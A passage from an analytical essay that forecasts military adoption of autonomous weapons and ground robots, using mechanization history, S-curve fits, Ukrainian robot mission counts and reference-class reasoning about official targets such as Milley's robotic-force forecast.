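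An army that keeps its vehicles for thirty years replaces about 3 percent of them each year, however good the new model is, while one that uses up its drones every month could switch its whole stock to a new design in a month if factories kept up. The Hoover essay puts the time from invention to use in Ukraine at weeks or months. In peacetime, though, drones sit in warehouses and go out of date, so a sensible army might delay a large order.

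An army could send a new targeting program to all its compatible drones within days. Mechanization had no equivalent, because factories had to build every truck. Many drones lack the cameras, processors and controls needed to run such a program, and an update could give every drone the same fault. There seems to be no public example of an army converting a large piloted fleet into autonomous weapons by software update, so the case for this effect is mostly theoretical.

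**Civilian industry.** Mechanization drew on civilian cars and trucks, and autonomous weapons draw on consumer electronics. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) found that new ideas quickly reached the enemy because so many drone parts were commercial. Russia soon copied Ukraine's improvised attack drones, while Ukraine struggled to match Russia's more specialized military models. But access to civilian industry does not guarantee fast adoption, since the interwar American army mechanized late despite the country's huge car industry. Losing access can stop adoption, however. Russian factories could not replace the electrical equipment that Russia had imported before the First World War, and Steckler says mass production of American autonomous drones would require alternatives to Chinese parts that do not yet exist.

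**Countermeasures.** Armies began buying large numbers of antitank guns almost twenty years after the first tank attack. In Ukraine, a new drone may face jamming or a new kind of interceptor within months. CNAS gives this rapid cycle as one reason drones had not brought either side a decisive advantage by early 2024. Countermeasures can increase adoption, because an army whose drones often fail has to buy more of them. Jamming also gives armies some reason to add autonomy.

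Tanks and piloted drones both free up fewer soldiers than they first appear to, because they need crews and mechanics. Autonomy could let one person supervise many drones, which would remove a limit that remained under mechanization. According to Steckler, however, drones still need a pilot for much of their work, so any estimate of how many soldiers autonomy would free up is largely a guess.

Autonomous weapons replace human judgment rather than muscle, which makes them harder to test than trucks. An officer could test a truck by loading it and timing it over a bad road. An autonomous weapon has to distinguish a soldier who is attacking from one who is surrendering, and no trial can cover every situation it will meet. Steckler expects trust to determine how widely armies use such systems. Piloted drones avoid this problem because a person still chooses the target, which helps explain why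 they have spread much faster.

The same difference makes mechanization a poor guide to how far autonomy could eventually go. Engines left most of the infantry's work to people, but a machine could do some of that work if it could cross the same ground and its software could match a soldier's judgment.

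## Turning the record into a forecast

A forecaster who wants a number has to choose a measure, estimate where adoption will stop and decide how fast an army will get there. New machines usually spread along an S-curve, and a short formula describes it:

s(t) = c / (1 + exp(-k(t - m)))

Here s(t) is the machines' share at time t, and exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. The ceiling, c, is the share at which adoption levels off. The midpoint, m, is the date when the share reaches half the ceiling. The speed, k, determines how steep the curve is.

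When the share is at 10 percent of the ceiling, the denominator equals 10, so the exp term equals 9. The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so the share reaches this point about 2.2/k years before the midpoint. By the same reasoning, it reaches 90 percent of the ceiling about 2.2/k years after the midpoint, so going from 10 to 90 percent takes about 4.4/k years.

While the share is far below the ceiling, it grows by nearly the same percentage each year, whatever the ceiling is. Forecasters can therefore learn the speed of adoption from early figures, but almost nothing about where it will level off.

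### Cars and horses on American roads

Fisher and Pry proposed a simple way to fit the curve when a new technology completely replaces an old one, so that the ceiling on its share is 100 percent. The logarithm of the ratio of the new technology's share to the old one's then rises in a straight line over time. Nakicenovic (1986), in *The Automobile Road to Technological Change*, applied this model to cars and horses in the United States. He left out farm animals and used the number of other horses and mules as a rough stand-in for horse-drawn vehicles.

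In 1905 Americans had just under 80,000 motor vehicles and about 3.3 million nonfarm horses and mules, a ratio of 0.024, whose natural logarithm is about -3.7. By 1917 the ratio was 1 and its logarithm was 0. The logarithm rose by 3.7 in twelve years, so its slope k is about 0.31 a year and the midpoint m is 1917. At that rate, motor vehicles should have taken about 14 years, from 1910 to 1924, to go from 10 to 90 percent of the combined total.

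For 1930, the curve predicts 56 cars for every animal, with cars making up just over 98 percent of the combined total. The actual figures were 23 million cars and 0.3 million nonfarm horses and mules, or 77 cars for every animal, which puts cars at just under 99 percent. The fit is good, though any curve that had nearly leveled off by the mid-1920s would have come close.

The choice of which animals to count matters more than the arithmetic. In 1905, motor vehicles made up 2.4 percent of the total if it excluded the 22 million draft animals on American farms, and 0.3 percent if it included them.

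Cars also dominated production before they dominated the roads. They made up half of new road vehicles in 1914 and half of the vehicles in use three years later. By 1924 nearly all new road vehicles were cars, about six years before horses were almost gone from the roads. An army's purchases can likewise indicate what its fleet will look like a few years later.

Nakicenovic's figures for other changes give a forecaster a range of speeds to choose from. The times in the last column come from fitting an S-curve with a 100 percent ceiling to the two points.

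| Change in the United States | First point | Second point | Time from 10 to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paved or otherwise surfaced roads | 10% in 1910 | About 90% in the mid-1980s | About 75 years |
| Steamships instead of sail, by tonnage | 1% in 1819 | Over 90% by the 1920s | About 65 years |
| Cars instead of nonfarm horses | 2.4% in 1905 | 50% in 1917 | About 14 years |
| Closed bodies on new cars | 1% in 1915 | 50% in 1925 | About 10 years |
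| Four-wheel brakes on new cars | Just over 1% in 1923 | 90% in 1927 | Under 3 years |

A better brake could spread through new cars in a few years because buyers were replacing their cars anyway and the roads did not have to change, whereas surfacing the roads took most of a century. Software that guides a drone to its target is more like the brake, while training and organizing an army around autonomous weapons is more like surfacing the roads.

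### When a good fit fails

A curve can fit the past well and still fail as a forecast. Nakicenovic also fitted curves to more than a century of American energy use, in which coal replaced wood and oil replaced coal, and projected that natural gas would become the main source after the 1980s. But *Energy scenarios* (Devezas, LePoire and colleagues, 2008) found that the regular pattern of replacement stopped in the mid-1980s, after which each main source contributed a fairly constant amount.

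The ceiling is especially hard to estimate while adoption is still growing. *The Automobile in a System Context* (Marchetti, 1983) used a three-parameter version of the curve to describe the spread of cars in nine countries. The third parameter allows the ceiling to be estimated from the data, but this works only if growth has already begun to slow for good. In the late 1920s, many analysts thought Americans had nearly all the cars they would ever want. According to Nakicenovic, the slowdown marked the point when cars had finished replacing horses, and people then began buying cars for trips that nobody had made by carriage. The country had 125 million cars by 1983, more than five times as many as in 1930.

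War can also reverse mechanization. Trucks made up 17 percent of the German army's combined total of trucks and horses in March 1939. In the force that invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, the share of motor vehicles was 49 percent. An S-curve through these two points reaches 90 percent in late 1944, but by then the army depended more on horses than before. The two counts cover different forces, and the second probably includes cars and motorcycles, so the estimated rate of growth is only approximate. But no S-curve could have predicted the reversal, because S-curves only rise.

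Ground robots could suffer a similar reversal. Vivdych reports Ukraine's claim that destroying Russian supply robots has forced Russia to use soldiers and armored vehicles for supply runs again. This is one side's claim about its own success, but it describes a plausible way a rising count could fall.

### Extending the robot missions

Ukraine's ground robots carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August. The monthly count grew 3.35-fold in seven months, or about 19 percent a month. At that rate, it doubles every four months and would reach about 200,000 by August 2027.

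That projection would have looked reasonable when Meanwhile in Ukraine described the growth as accelerating in September. But growth of 19 percent a month would have produced about 42,000 missions in November, and UNITED24 Media reported 31,769, a quarter fewer. If growth continued at its August-to-November average of about 8 percent a month, the count for August 2027 would be 64,000. At the October-to-November rate, it would be about 35,000.

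The curves in the next table all pass through the January and August figures but assume different ceilings.

| Assumed ceiling, missions per month | Predicted for November 2026 | Predicted for August 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 32,000 | 39,000 |
| 100,000 | 38,000 | 79,000 |
| 300,000 | 41,000 | 134,000 |
| None | 42,000 | 200,000 |

The curve with the lowest ceiling predicts November best, but it is over a quarter too high for April, when growth was still picking up, so one S-curve doesn't describe the whole year well. A few more months of data should help show whether the autumn slowdown marks a ceiling or only a pause. More data may not settle the question, since analysts in the late 1920s had much more than this when they wrongly concluded that the car market was full.

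Even a perfect forecast of the number of robot trips would not give the robots' share of the work. Calculating that share also requires the total number of supply and evacuation trips by every means, including trucks, aerial drones and soldiers on foot, and there seems to be no public figure for it. If the whole front needs 60,000 trips a month, robots did 53 percent of them in November, and a forecast of 200,000 robot trips could not come true unless the need grew. If the front needs 300,000, robots did 11 percent, and 200,000 would be two-thirds.

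Using a total just because it is available can be worse than having no total. Ukrainian troops logged 1.8 million mission results in September 2026. If those include the month's roughly 28,500 robot trips, robots made up 1.6 percent of the total. That figure compares supply trips with every kind of mission, which helps explain why it is so far below the 80 percent share of frontline logistics that one army corps reports for robots.

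Losses provide another check on the projection. At the rate one company reported, a robot lasts about 30 missions, so 200,000 missions a month would destroy about 80,000 robots a year. President Zelensky ordered 50,000 for 2026. Evacuating the wounded uses up robots even faster. LB.ua reports that in Ukraine's First Medical Battalion, an evacuation robot called the Maul evacuates an average of 1.92 wounded soldiers before it is lost, and that just over half of its missions succeed. If each successful trip brings back one person, a Maul lasts fewer than four trips. If a tenth of the 200,000 missions were evacuations like these, they alone would use up more than 5,000 robots a month.

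### Milley's third of the military

General Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the best-known current forecast of a robotic force in July 2024. Ceder, writing for Military Times, quotes him as saying that "maybe 25% to a third of the U.S. military will be robotic" in ten to fifteen years, or between 2034 and 2039. Axios' *One-third of U.S. military could be robotic, Milley predicts* reports that he expected other countries' forces to be similar and the number of human troops to fall. He did not specify what would be counted in the share.

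Reference-class forecasting starts with the outcomes of similar past cases before considering what is special about the new one. The closest cases are the four earlier official targets and forecasts for robots that specified both a share and a date that has now passed. They are the two goals Congress set in 2000, the Army's prediction for Future Combat Systems, and Russia's 30 percent target. All four failed, if read as their makers most likely meant them.

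Success is still possible after four failures. Laplace's rule of succession, a common correction, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of cases, which gives 1/6, or 17 percent. The three American cases overlapped, so they are less informative than three separate ones. If they count as a single case, there are two failures and the rule gives 1/4. A reasonable starting estimate of the chance that Milley's forecast succeeds is therefore 17 to 25 percent. Fye's study of technology forecasts in general, which Kott and Perconti cite, found that 14 percent of forecasts for eleven or more years ahead succeeded.

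The size of past errors can also help adjust current forecasts. The American plan of 1941 called for 57 percent of divisions to be armored or motorized, but the army ended the war with 18 percent, about a third of the planned share. Applying the same ratio to Milley's range would give 8 to 11 percent. The military fell even further short of Congress's goal for ground combat vehicles, with a result near zero.

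Those errors mostly concern large, durable equipment. For the other ways of counting, a forecaster has to work out each share separately.

Drones made up 41 percent of American military aircraft in 2010, so by a count of all aircraft, American forces had already met Milley's forecast fourteen years before he made it. The 2010 figures imply about 11,000 crewed aircraft. If that number stays the same, the 90,000 small drones that the Pentagon has ordered or planned under its Drone Dominance Program would make up nearly 90 percent of the total.

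Armies replace ground combat vehicles slowly. An army that keeps them for thirty years and gets its first good robotic model in 2030 will replace 30 percent of its fleet by 2039. If a quarter of the new vehicles are robots, they will make up 7.5 percent of the fleet. To reach 25 percent by 2039, the army would have to make five of every six new vehicles robotic from the first year.

**Damage.** Ukrainian and Russian officers claim that drones account for 70 to 80 percent of losses or fire missions. This is the best evidence from a long land war, but it is probably too high. The American air war against Iran suggests a much lower figure. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days and sent about 1,300 one-way attack drones to the region during the year. Even if all of those drones had hit separate targets in those 38 days, they would have accounted for about a tenth of the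 targets struck. Counting larger drones that carry missiles would raise the uncrewed share somewhat.

**Tasks and units.** The estimate for tasks is the weakest because nobody publishes a full count of an army's tasks. The share of units is easier to estimate. Russia's new drone branch may have about 5 percent of the country's authorized troops, and a former Ukrainian minister puts Ukraine's drone units at 20 percent. The US Army has preferred to spread its drones among ordinary units, so its share of drone units stays low however many drones it buys.

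Suppose that 40 percent of an army fights and 60 percent supports it, and that machines take over a third of the fighters' work and a tenth of the supporters'. The machines would do the work of 19 percent of the soldiers. In the brigade described at the start, every three jobs the machines took over created two new ones for crews and mechanics. At that rate, the army would need only 6 percent fewer people. If better software cut the new jobs to one for every three taken over, it would need 13 percent fewer.

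The ranges below illustrate the method with rough judgments, based on this evidence, about the United States in 2039. They are meant to contain the outcome about two times in three.

| Measure | Without a long land war | After a long land war with a capable enemy |
|---|---|---|
| All aircraft, including small drones | 85–95% | 95–99% |
| Ground combat vehicles | 0–10% | 5–30% |
| Damage inflicted | 10–30% | 40–75% |
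| Tasks done | 2–10% | 10–35% |
| Units | 1–5% | 5–20% |
| People replaced | 0–5% | 3–13% |

The chance of war can matter more than any detail of the technology. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of such a war before 2039 at 20 percent, and the probability that uncrewed systems would cause more than 25 percent of damage at 90 percent with the war and 25 percent without it. The overall probability is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 38 percent. The forecast also depends on what "robotic" means. If it is measured by people replaced instead of damage, and the probabilities are 5 percent with the war and 1 percent without it, the overall probability is just under 2 percent.

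Forecasters should then adjust the estimate within each range for supply and cost. If American factories still needed Chinese batteries and motors when a war with China began, the lower half of the wartime range would be more likely. Cost affects the equipment count most. A billion dollars buys 10,000 Switchblades at $100,000 each, or a million drones at $1,000 each, which is more than Ukraine usually pays.

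### The forecasts of AI that were too slow

Past robot targets were too optimistic, but recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of results. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still predicted progress that was too slow. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and their error was small. Their predictions for the next six months tended to come true in six to eighteen months.

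Some of the misses were very large. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date given for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September.

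Todd attributes part of his error to judging growth in percentage points instead of proportionally. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent is comparable to a rise from 10 to 20 percent, not from 10 to 12. An S-curve accounts for this, since the ratio of the adopted share to the remaining share roughly doubles in both cases. Someone who forecast the adoption of autonomous weapons by adding a percentage point a year to today's small share could make the same mistake.

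However, Todd and most other forecasters were right to expect little change so far in the output or employment of the economy as a whole. The AI Forecast Ledger website's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) shows a similar split, though in a very small sample of predictions chosen for their prominence. In August 2026, it listed five settled predictions. The one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four misses were about work: that radiologists would become obsolete, that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

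An obvious explanation for both errors is that software improves quickly but organizations adopt it slowly. This explains a good deal, including why Kott and Perconti's forecasters did better on information technology than on weapons and vehicles, and why the American military's targeting software spread faster than its autonomous drones.

But there are exceptions in both directions. Forecasters also underestimated the use of AI, expecting it to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 5.7 percent. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. In Ukraine, cheap drones and ground robots spread faster than most people had expected, even though factories had to build every one. And Congress's goal for ground vehicles failed partly because the software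 could not yet drive across rough country, not only because fielding was slow.

Motives may explain some of the difference. Generals and legislators who announce a target often want to raise money or create urgency, and company leaders want investors. Superforecasters, who have no product to sell, underestimated AI. A forecaster should probably discount an official's target for robots more heavily than an outside expert's estimate of what software will be able to do.

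The failures since 2000 may therefore make the starting chance of 17 to 25 percent too low for measures that depend mainly on software and cheap hardware, such as the share of damage. They are a better guide to combat vehicles and headcount, because better AI alone does not replace old vehicles or remove the need for mechanics.

Forecasting the use of autonomous weapons takes one more step, because their share of strikes is the uncrewed share multiplied by the fraction of uncrewed strikes in which software selects the target. The ranges for damage can serve as a rough guide to the uncrewed share. Without a long war, multiplying 10 to 30 percent by 0 to 20 percent gives 0 to 6 percent. With a long war, multiplying 40 to 75 percent by 10 to 60 percent gives 4 to 45 percent. These figures are also illustrations. The second range is wide because software could spread through a stock of short-lived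 drones as fast as four-wheel brakes spread through new cars, but only if commanders and governments allow it.

### Questions that AI forecasters could answer

A planner can now use AI for some of this forecasting. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, such as those in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. Hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. Prediction markets and the Metaculus website were quicker, but they cover only a limited number of questions of general interest. A planner can now ask an AI system a narrow question about one weapon or one army and get a good forecast.

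The question has to name a measure, a source and a date, which Milley's did not. One example is whether DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield software, will record at least 60,000 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in August 2027. Only one of the four curves, the one with a ceiling of 40,000, implies no. Another example is whether at least 10 percent of the ground combat vehicles in the US Army's operational units will be uncrewed at the end of 2035.

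Long-range questions about robot forces are harder for these systems because the answers depend so much on whether a war happens first. Alexander lists conditional forecasting, which means estimating one event assuming another occurs, among the abilities researchers still need to test. A planner could ask for the Army's 2035 share twice, once assuming a long war with China and once assuming none. If the two answers barely differed, the record of 1939 to 1945 and of Ukraine since 2022 would be a good reason to distrust them.
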